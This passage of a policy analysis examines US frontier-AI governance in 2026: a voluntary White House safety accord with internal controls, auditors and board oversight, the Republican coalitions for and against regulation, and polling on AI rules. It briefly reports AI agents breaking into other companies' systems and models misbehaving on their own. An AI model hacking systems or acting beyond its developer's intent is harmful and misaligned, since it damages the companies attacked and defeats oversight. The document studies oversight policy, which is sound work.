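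Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Trump had also faced pressure from his own side, including a letter from conservative allies. An electoral motive is plausible, but the evidence is mostly that the signing came five weeks before the midterms. Kight and colleagues note that until mid-September, much of the campaign argument about AI was about data centres and electricity bills.

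### What the companies promised

The signed text commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the wording, which comes to this:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack into systems.
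2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

Listed companies already handle their accounts in much the same way. Congress made much of that system compulsory in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It also created a public body to inspect auditors, and criminal penalties for executives who knowingly certify false accounts. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has a similar structure but no inspectors or penalties.

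Each company decides what its own controls should be and chooses who audits them. In Wheeler (2026), *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), mainly criticises the pact for letting companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Under the June order, participating developers show their models to the government, but the order covers only models with strong hacking abilities. The accord covers a much wider range of dangers, including models that misbehave on their own, but the auditors report to the company's board. None of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public.

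A company that broke its public promise might still face some legal risk, because doing so could count as a deceptive practice under the Federal Trade Commission Act. The accord's loose wording would make such a case hard to prove.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence (SI) Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows how external audits and board committees work when the law requires them.

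In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that the administration opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The two remarks are compatible if "guardrails" means voluntary commitments, which is the approach the administration has taken so far.

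The accord had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the task force and the six companies added some on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is weaker, because the White House says the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

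The document previously had no dates, so these are progress, and they make it possible to say that a company is late. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the accord remains nonbinding, as Semafor reported in a story quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

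### A step towards law or a substitute for it

People who want regulation disagree about whether to welcome the accord. It could prepare the way for a law or give Congress an excuse not to pass one.

The text leaves the first possibility open by saying that it may eventually make sense to codify the measures in laws or regulations, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". As a precedent, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to Biden's White House in July 2023, and the reporting duty in Biden's order followed three months later. Voluntary practice also weakens the usual objections to a law, because a company that has already hired an auditor can hardly argue that hiring one is unworkable.

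The evidence for the second possibility comes mainly from the administration itself. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, Vance advocated working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump did ask Congress that day for one law, which would adopt the term "super intelligence".

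New proposals for legislation have not stopped since the accord, and Congress had three serious frontier bills before it in early December. But nearly all their sponsors are Democrats, most of whom would probably have wanted a law anyway. The Republicans who were open to one in September are a better test of whether the accord has reduced demand for legislation. Thune was then working with Ted Cruz to bring back his bill with the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, which would make frontier developers guard against catastrophic risks under federal oversight. If that effort fades while the companies appear to be keeping their promises, the accord will have worked as a substitute for a law.

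The White House most likely intended it as one. A bill's sponsor can still use it as a first draft, copying the four layers almost word for word and adding a government office to receive the auditors' reports and a fine for companies that fail to hire an auditor. The six signatories would find it awkward to oppose duties they have already accepted in public. They could still fight the fine and the disclosure of reports to the government, which are the parts that would change their legal position.

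This distinction also matters for the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from the Democrat Adam Schiff. Hashim and colleagues suggest in the newsletter Transformer that the bill would in effect formalise the administration's present approach. That is a fair description of the routine, since officials already invite developers to show them models before release, but the legal terms are very different. Schiff's bill would require approval before the release of an advanced model, whereas the June order expressly disclaims preclearance and the accord involves no government approval at all. If supporters present the bill as simple codification, the White House will probably cite the order against them.

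### Telling a change of policy from a change of tone

Trump's statements are a poor guide to his administration's AI policy. In less than ten weeks, he dismissed the need for guardrails, signed an accord promising some, said he didn't mind them, and then told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation. Throughout that period, developers faced no formal penalty for ignoring the voluntary framework or the accord. Dates, penalties, staff and published results are better evidence because each places a burden on the government or the companies.

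| Sign | Position in early December 2026 | What would show a real change |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Companies have a date for hiring auditors but none for completing audits | A date for the first audit report, and a public response if a company misses it |
| Penalties | None for developers under the June order or the accord | Fines, loss of federal contracts or a power to delay a release |
| Staff | The NSA decides which models count; CAISI has no role in the June order; the task force's leaders have other full-time jobs | A permanent office with its own budget and technical staff |
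| Published results | The hacking test is classified, officials announced the August framework without its contents, and auditors report to company boards | Published audit findings, or at least a list of companies that have complied |

The administration has a mixed record of meeting its AI deadlines. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in April that agencies had missed several under earlier orders. The Commerce Department was late with its review of state AI laws. This also delayed the FCC, whose own task began only 90 days after Commerce had identified the laws in question. The June framework, by contrast, was ready almost on time, possibly because the White House cared more about it after Mythos.

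Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's hacking abilities would help attackers. The government could still publish the number of models it has tested and the names of the companies that took part. It also needs enough expertise to check companies' claims and evaluate models itself because, as one specialist pointed out to Axios, developers have a commercial interest in advertising how powerful their models are.

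Penalties are the hardest of the four to get from a president who dislikes regulation, but some don't depend on Congress. The order on "woke" AI already attaches conditions to federal purchases. The administration could use the same method to enforce the accord, by buying frontier models only from companies whose external auditors had reported. This wouldn't affect a company with no interest in government business, but the six that signed could lose federal sales if they broke a promise that is so far only moral.

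## Finding allies inside the Republican party

A binding federal duty on AI developers needs Republican votes, because Democrats will still be four senators short of ending a filibuster in 2027. Many Republicans worry about AI, but their concerns differ. A senator who wants to keep advanced chips out of China may have no interest in a bill about chatbots.

Mitchell's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (2026) describes four camps on the right. "Accelerationists" want AI built quickly with few rules, while populists, pro-family conservatives and national security hawks each have reasons to resist them. Tim Estes, whose company makes AI products for children's online safety, told Mitchell that the three sceptical camps make up at least 80% of Trump's base, but he offered no evidence for the number. The four camps also leave out the governors who defend state authority and the congressional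 leaders who decide what reaches the floor, and anyone counting votes would need to consider both.

### What each group supports and rejects

| Group | Main fear | Documented act | Restriction it supports | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populists: Senator Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon | Lost jobs, and too much power for a few companies | Hawley's bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal for an Energy Department testing programme | Compulsory testing of frontier models; Bannon also wants government approval | Letting companies police themselves |
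| Religious and family conservatives: Texas state senator Angela Paxton, the Institute for Family Studies | Harm to children and to human dignity | Paxton's 2025 open letter against the moratorium on state AI laws | Child-safety rules | A federal block on such rules; for Paxton, also broad rules that inhibit innovation |
| China hawks: Senators Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts | American technology strengthening China | Cotton's 2025 Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips | Export controls | Freer sales of advanced chips to China |
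| Defenders of state authority: Governors Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders | Washington taking power from the states | Sanders's 2025 letter to congressional leaders, which 16 other governors signed | State AI laws | Federal preemption |
| Free-market wing: Senator Ted Cruz | Rules that slow American companies | The Take It Down Act of 2025, which Cruz sponsored | Narrow bans on harmful uses | Different AI rules in every state |
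| Leaders and negotiators: Senator John Thune, Speaker Mike Johnson, Representative Jay Obernolte | Losing the race with China; for Thune, catastrophic risks too | Thune's frontier AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar | Duties to report and reduce serious risks (Thune); published safety frameworks (Obernolte) | Compulsory testing before release (Thune); a halt to AI development (Johnson) |

These groups agree most easily on what they oppose. Populists, family conservatives and governors all fought the 2025 moratorium, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Far fewer of them would vote for a federal duty on developers. A governor can defend a state's right to regulate AI while wanting little regulation at any level. The 17 governors who signed Sanders's letter also used it to praise Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", as Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

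Paxton is an example of a limited ally. She told Woolf that she wanted Texas to remain a "light touch regulation state", but the Texas legislature had just passed AI rules to protect children. If Congress had overridden those rules, she could have done nothing about it until the next regular session, almost two years away. A sponsor could probably win her support for a child-safety bill and might lose it by adding a licence for frontier models.

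Religious conservatives often have deep fears about AI but make modest requests. Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative campaign strategist who now works on AI safety, told Woolf that the central issue on the right is "man's place in the cosmos", the belief that God made human beings in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Yet in the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), an open letter to Trump, Christian leaders asked only for safe and responsible development alongside American leadership, and said they didn't want the AI revolution to slow down. Michael Toscano, who runs the technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, has gone further. In January 2026 he wanted a government working group on technology and the family, and by May he was asking for compulsory testing.

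China hawks have been willing to oppose the president, notably over sales of Nvidia's chips. In December 2025 Ricketts and the Democrat Chris Coons introduced a bill to stop the Commerce Department licensing more powerful AI chips for China for 30 months. But neither this bill nor Cotton's restricts what an American company may train or release at home. Fear of China can also lead hawks to oppose domestic rules, so they are likely to ask a sponsor how long any test would delay an American model.

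Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has tried to unite most of these groups with her "Trump America AI Act". She told Mitchell that the president had asked her to introduce it. The bill would create a single federal rulebook with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". Estes thought everyone except the big technology donors could support it, but he may have underestimated opposition from governors. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *A GOP revolt over AI is taking shape* (2026), DeSantis called the administration's attempt to preempt state laws "bad policy" and "even worse politics" in June 2026, days after the Florida attorney general he had picked sued OpenAI.

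### Hawley's appeal to his party

Hawley made the populist case most fully in June 2026, at a gala for American Compass, a think tank that wants conservative economic policy to favour workers. He said Republicans could be "the party of the boardroom" or "the party of the covenant", which would put workers, families and small towns ahead of donors and share prices. He warned that AI, left to itself, would "gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen". His office published these passages in *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026). American Compass lists the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and senior aides to JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio among the guests, so they were at least willing to hear him.

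The speech gives conservatives reasons to restrict AI that don't come from Democrats, which helps Republicans who expect to be accused of helping the other side. Hawley's article in The Free Press a few days later, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026), better explains the laws he wants. He asks for binding rules that would make data-centre companies supply their own power and protect household electricity rates and local water. He also promotes his GUARD Act, which would create criminal penalties for companies whose products solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm.

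The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 in April 2026, so every Republican on the committee accepted criminal liability for some AI companies. Few would have predicted this from the party's general statements about regulation. In June, Hawley complained of pressure against a floor vote and blamed technology companies.

He also writes in the article that "a country governed by experts is not a republic". This is hard to reconcile with his bill to test advanced AI at the Energy Department, since only experts could run the tests. He seems to object more to experts who answer to shareholders than to those who answer to elected officials. In September he described the bill in mild terms, telling reporters that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

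### Thune, Johnson and the light touch

In September 2026 Thune said that "Congress has a job to do" on AI. His bill shows how his support for guardrails on frontier models is compatible with his call for a "light touch".

Thune explained the bill to Axios on September 23. Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, reports that it would make companies disclose serious risks from frontier models and plan how to address them. Testing before release would be voluntary, whereas Democrats wanted to make it mandatory. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted to let the Commerce Department write AI rules, but Thune feared this would give the executive too much power. Thune's light touch would therefore impose legal duties on developers but give officials little discretion to add to them.

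Thune also said that Trump, with whom he had spoken privately, was "not really dug in" against guardrails and mainly wanted companies to find their own ways to secure their systems. Six days later, Trump signed the accord in which six companies promised to do that. Thune was right about the president's position, but that position gives people who want a statute little reason for optimism.

Johnson's position was less clear. He told reporters on September 14 that "we may need to do something", and on September 15 that companies "can self-police". He ruled out a halt to AI development, saying America would lose its edge over China. A sponsor needed his consent to a floor vote more than his enthusiasm. Obernolte, a California Republican, was his party's lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a September House bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan that combined duties on large developers with preemption.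 Kight and colleagues reported that even he doubted a longer House session that month would produce a law.

On September 11, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the Senate negotiations the most likely route to legislation that year. By September 29, the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz, who was working on the bill with Klobuchar, said it still lacked bipartisan agreement, so his committee could not take it up until after the election. Their story appeared on the morning of the day Trump signed the accord, so the accord probably did not cause the breakdown. A more likely cause is that the terms Thune would accept were too weak for the Democrats whose votes he needed.

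### Organisations that Republicans might listen to

Republicans who support AI rules will face accusations that they are helping Democrats and China, and backing from conservative organisations makes that pressure easier to resist. Three such organisations have tried to provide this backing, using different methods.

Steinhauser leads the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit. He is a former organiser in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009 against government spending and the party establishment. The Alliance campaigns on both immediate harms, such as chatbots that worsen a mental health crisis, and the long-term danger of losing control of AI. It can therefore start a conversation with a legislator by talking about a teenager harmed by a chatbot, and bring up frontier models later.

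The Alliance for a Better Future started in March 2026, shortly after the White House proposed its light-touch legislative framework. It is a coalition of established groups, including the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the American Principles Project. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* reported that it planned to spend at least $10 million on lobbying and advertising during the year. Its members were familiar in Republican offices long before they took up AI, so opponents would struggle to portray them as newcomers posing as conservatives.

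Opponents have done that to Humans First. The group grew out of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does technical and policy research, and two CAIS staff members incorporated it in January 2026. It launched in March with a left wing and a right wing under one nonpartisan name. Steinhauser had recommended Amy Kremer to lead the right wing. She had chaired a Tea Party group and helped organise the rally that preceded the Capitol riot on January 6, 2021, so her loyalty to Trump was hard to question.

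The joint organisation lasted about a month in public. In April it became a purely conservative group chaired by Kremer. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said that the two sides worked differently and even used different vocabulary. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* suggests that criticism from conservatives with access to Trump also played a significant part in the change.

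Those critics call Humans First "astroturf", a campaign that pretends to come from ordinary citizens. They point to its links with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Some of what they say is true. CAIS gave Humans First a loan, and CAIS had itself received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances. Kremer says her group has taken no money from Moskovitz. But she told Transformer that it had not repaid the CAIS loan, and she would not disclose the amount. (Transformer gets most of its own funding from the same foundation, under its new name, Coefficient Giving.)

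The outside loan to Humans First doesn't mean its supporters are insincere. In July the group sponsored protests against data centres in several states. More than 30 people marched through smoke and rain at one in New Jersey, and those who spoke to Transformer included Republicans, Democrats and people who belonged to neither party. They knew little about Humans First beyond its name. They were genuinely angry about a data centre in their town, but there is no reason to assume they would call a senator about model testing.

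Dropping the left wing didn't end the attacks either. Schmad (2026), in *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion*, told Fox News readers that the group had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for the protests. The Institute for Family Studies works across party lines with less risk. It backs *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and Progressive Democrats of America, but shares no staff, name or budget with them. New groups could copy this, and would be wise to disclose their funding before an opponent does. More money is coming. In July, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project aimed at conservatives.

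### The May letter and the June order

Humans First sent Trump its best-known letter on May 15, 2026, signed by more than 60 of his allies. Around three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Bannon, Kremer, Steinhauser, Toscano and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for AI regulation for years.

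The signatories asked for an executive order requiring companies to submit potentially dangerous frontier models for testing and get government approval before releasing them. They compared the most powerful systems to nuclear materials and aircraft, and mentioned models that could help design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. "We know that we cannot trust these companies to police themselves," they wrote (quoted in *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

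Trump signed his June order eighteen days after the signatories sent their letter. The order included a version of the test they wanted, but it did not make the test mandatory or require approval. It focused on hacking and left out the letter's example of bioweapons.

The dates alone are not enough to credit them even with the test. The White House was already weighing several options when the letter arrived, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their models. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported that even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval. The draft order got weaker after the letter, with a shorter review period. The letter might have helped the aides who persuaded Trump to sign something, but no published account of the signing says so. Daniel Schiff, a policy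 scientist at Purdue University, doubted that the letter alone would move policy and thought the coalition's ability to fund candidates and talk to church groups mattered more.

### Telling an ally from a sympathetic speaker

Republican politicians express many worries about AI. To predict how they will vote, it helps to know whether they have sponsored or cosponsored a bill, whether they have voted against their leaders, and whether their position has hurt them politically.

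Cosponsoring a bill takes little effort, but it ties a member to a text that opponents can quote. An ally who then lobbies for the bill is more useful. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September to hold a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium is weak evidence of where individual senators stand, because the majority included some who had been ready to pass it. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, yet in September 2026 he publicly disagreed with Trump's claim that AI fears were a "hoax". He wanted companies to design their own rules first and Congress to codify some of them, and he was about to retire, so he risked little by contradicting the president. Someone who heard only his remark about Trump's claim might have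 mistaken him for an ally.

A Republican who sincerely opposes a measure may still vote for it without knowing it is in the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the House bill that contained the moratorium, then said she hadn't known it was there and would have voted no. A sponsor should send friendly members the exact clause before the vote, with an explanation of what it does.

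Willingness to take political risks is the best evidence of a politician's commitment, and the rarest. Hawley and DeSantis both criticised Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws while technology companies and investors were financing super PACs to oppose politicians sceptical of AI. Sanders took less risk by praising the president and his bill while objecting to one provision. Her approach is weaker evidence of commitment, but it explains how she got 16 other governors to sign. A campaign needs a few politicians like Hawley to write bills and many more like Sanders who will join when the risk is low.

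Thune is a special case because he was the Senate majority leader. He has worked on AI legislation for years and has his own bill, but by late September he still hadn't reintroduced it or given it floor time.

### How these alliances fail

Loyalty to Trump is the most common reason Republicans hold back on AI regulation. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they barely discussed regulation at their weekly policy lunch on September 15, even though alarm was spreading through Congress. Trump had dismissed the need for AI guardrails the day before. Kremer believes that "the president can be moved on issues", and she may be right. But a group whose main asset is its loyalty to Trump has little leverage when he refuses, because it can't oppose him without giving up that asset. The accord has made this harder, since a loyal Republican can now say that the president has dealt with the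 problem.

Allies may also want conflicting laws. In October Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform that includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). China hawks would welcome the export controls. Visa restrictions would suit populists who object to technology companies' foreign workers, but could drive away Democrats whose votes any frontier bill needs. Preemption also divides the party. Obernolte was prepared to offer it in exchange for federal duties, but DeSantis rejects it. A sponsor can keep such a coalition together by agreeing with its members on one narrow clause and letting each group campaign separately for its other demands.

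Allies also leave office. Greene resigned from Congress in January 2026, and both Tillis and DeSantis finish their terms in January 2027. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, campaigned for the Senate on taking on Big Tech but lost to the Democrat James Talarico (Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert, *Democrats win US Senate, ending Republican dominance*, 2026). Among opponents of regulation, David Sacks has moved to an advisory role and his fellow adviser Sriram Krishnan has left the White House.

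The November elections gave Democrats control of the agenda in both chambers from January, so a sponsor will then need Cruz, Thune and Johnson mainly for their votes and any influence they have with Trump. Hawley's position changes less, because he never had much control over the schedule. He could be one of the four Republican senators a bill needs to get past a filibuster, and in return he would probably want child safety measures and compulsory testing, which many Democrats already want.

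## Choosing the arguments: what voters think and what persuades them

A Republican senator who worries about AI still has to explain a vote for regulation to voters, most of whom would probably accept it. In 2026 slightly more than half of Republicans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, and a similar share said the government had done too little to regulate it. But few people base their vote on AI, and Trump's opinion of a bill may matter more to Republicans than any argument for it.

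### What voters want

Research centres with no stake in AI legislation ran the four surveys in the table. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers trust in regulators, and its *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers competition between countries. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government had done enough, and published the results in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, on the pace of development.

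| Survey | Dates and sample | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 5,119 adults | Little or no confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" | 67% | 74% | 61% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20, 1,330 adult citizens | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 53% |
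| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 3,488 adults | It is extremely or very important that the US be "the world's leader in developing" AI | 43% | 34% | 54% |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 24–28, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |

The Republican majorities are thin. Annenberg's margin of error is 3.5 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so the true share of Republicans who want more regulation could be just under half. But only 8% of all respondents said the government had done too much, while another 26% thought it had done about the right amount. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, said in Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

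Opinion on the pace of AI barely changed between February and September. In February, 63% of respondents told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC got 64% in September, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and some AI executives had suggested slowing down. The two pollsters asked different questions, and Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, so the comparison could hide a small rise or fall. Another September poll, reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), found that only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

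Republican opinion has moved quickly before. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later, after ChatGPT came out. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The surveys are now old, and most of these officials did not expect to make AI policy themselves. But the results show that many Republican politicians had no fixed objection to regulating AI before their party's leaders made an issue of it.

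Hatz and colleagues also found that Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI and disagreed more about policy. Advocates may therefore not need long to persuade Republicans that AI is risky. It is harder to persuade them that a government rule would help, since 61% of them doubt that the government can regulate AI well. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026) nevertheless reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test.

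### Support and salience

Salience is how much an issue weighs in a voter's choice. Blue Rose Research (2026), a data firm that works for Democrats, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance in early 2026. It also found that AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

Campaigners sometimes present evidence of support as evidence of salience. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) cites a poll in which 71% of Republicans preferred a local candidate who supported regulating AI because of the size of its risks. The question included a reason to say yes, and the imagined candidates differed only on AI. In a real election, a Republican who wanted AI rules might have to vote for a Democrat to get them, and so vote against their own views on immigration and taxes. AP-NORC's finding that about eight in ten adults think it very important to keep AI under human control has a similar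 limit, because respondents could call every goal very important.

A minority that cares strongly about an issue can outweigh a large majority that cares little. Suppose 60,000 voters in a district want stricter AI rules and 10,000 want looser ones, but only 1% of the first group would change their vote over AI, compared with 10% of the second. A candidate who backs stricter rules would gain 600 votes and lose 1,000.

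Data centres are the part of the AI debate most likely to affect votes, because each one is built in a particular town. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of respondents opposed building one in their area and 21% supported it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) noted in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centres had become prominent in major midterm races. It is unclear how much the issue helps a bill on frontier models, because a council can reject a data centre without anyone testing the AI models that would run in it.

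Low salience also gives politicians some freedom. If few people follow AI policy, a Republican senator who votes for compulsory testing is unlikely to lose many voters over it, and has more reason to worry about the president and donors.

### How wording changes the answer

Annenberg found that 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Two months later, in another pollster's survey of 750 Republican voters, 81% said the government should be able to delay the release of an AI system. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, commissioned the second survey.

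Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) asked respondents to suppose that "national security experts" had already found "a serious cybersecurity or biological threat" in a new system. The delay would last only "until those risks are addressed". This wording settled in the bill's favour the points that people in Congress would fight over: who decides that a model is dangerous, on what evidence, and for how long the government can hold it back.

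Some of the 28-point gap arises because the polls asked about different things. They also sampled different groups, with ARI surveying voters and Annenberg surveying adults. The ARI result is useful for drafting a bill because it suggests that Republicans will accept a power to delay if it is temporary, covers named dangers and depends on experts they trust. It is poor evidence that 81% of Republicans would support an actual bill. Support was lower without those assurances. In the same survey, 71% preferred mandatory testing before release, 17% voluntary testing and 12% no testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, which also favours regulation, asked about a "formal review process" before release, and 64% of Republicans supported it, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel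 about AI?*

Mentioning China has not reversed these results. Balara (2025) reported for Fox News that eight in ten voters wanted careful development to manage risks, while two in ten wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a similar preference for safety over winning the race in two states that Trump carried. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping America's lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose the rules and that more Republicans favoured them than opposed them.

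In March 2025 the firm found stronger support, with a majority in every party for stricter rules. Republican support may have fallen a little since then. The 2025 question also described a milder downside, that American companies would become less competitive rather than that the country would lose its lead. Voters want both safety and an advantage over China, and most choose safety only when a pollster makes them choose.

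A single word may matter just as much when a bill involves other countries. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) asked whether the United States should coordinate with "other countries" on AI regulation or act independently, and six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently. In an earlier Gallup poll, the options were working with a large group of allies, a small group of allies or nobody, and only 19% of Republicans chose nobody. The comparison is rough because Gallup asked about developing AI, not regulating it. Still, a sponsor who wants shared testing standards with Britain or Japan would do better to call those countries allies.

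### Seven arguments and what each leaves out

Supporters of AI restrictions use at least seven framings, and each leads more naturally to some laws than to others.

| Framing | Who uses it | Restriction it supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection | Josh Hawley, family-policy groups | Penalties for chatbots that solicit children or encourage self-harm | Models that can hack or help make weapons |
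| National security | Tom Cotton, Pete Ricketts | Chip export controls, tests for hacking and weapons abilities | Harm to workers and children |
| State authority | Ron DeSantis, Sarah Huckabee Sanders | A defence of state AI laws against preemption | Any federal duty on developers |
| Human dignity and faith | Brendan Steinhauser, Christian leaders | Limits on AI meant to replace or surpass people, though most requests so far are general | Technical duties such as audits |
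| Jobs | Steve Bannon, trade unions | Retraining, limits on automation | The safety of the models themselves |
| Distrust of large technology companies | Bannon, the Democratic representative Greg Casar | Outside audits, legal liability, bans on specific business practices | Dangerous models from small or foreign developers |
| Catastrophic risk | AI safety groups, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders | Compulsory testing, a pause, a ban on superintelligence | Everyday harms such as fraud |

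The most widespread worry is about jobs. Seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. But Annenberg found that 32% of employed Republicans feared losing work or hours to AI, against 50% of employed Democrats. The jobs argument also gives weak support to a frontier bill. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main fear was self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night, and testing whether a model can design a pathogen would not address that fear.

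Child protection has the best record in Congress, as the GUARD Act's unanimous committee vote showed. The polling evidence is weaker than it looks. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, found in its *National Tracking Poll* (2026) that 63% of voters agreed that AI will expose young people to harmful content. But the poll asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to inflate agreement.

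The argument for state authority suits governors and legislators better than voters. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on AI, 52% chose the federal government. The argument can defeat a preemption clause, but anyone who uses it will find it awkward to ask Congress for a national rule later.

Politicians who want different remedies share a distrust of technology companies. Casar has a bill to stop companies using personal data to set individual prices and wages, while Bannon wants the president to take on the technology "broligarchs" directly, according to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*. Appeals to this distrust may be becoming less persuasive to ordinary Republicans. In Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Republicans with little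 or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly fell from 60% in 2024 to 53% in 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 59% to 65%. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to a Harris poll that Axios (2026) published.

Advocates can probably now raise catastrophic risk with ordinary voters, though they used to consider it too strange a topic. More than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI in a poll described by Mousicos (2026) in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, and keeping AI under human control is as popular among Republicans as among Democrats. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports majority support even for a pause on AI and a ban on superintelligence. That bill is far from passing, so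 the poll is mainly evidence that public support does little for a bill without votes in Congress.

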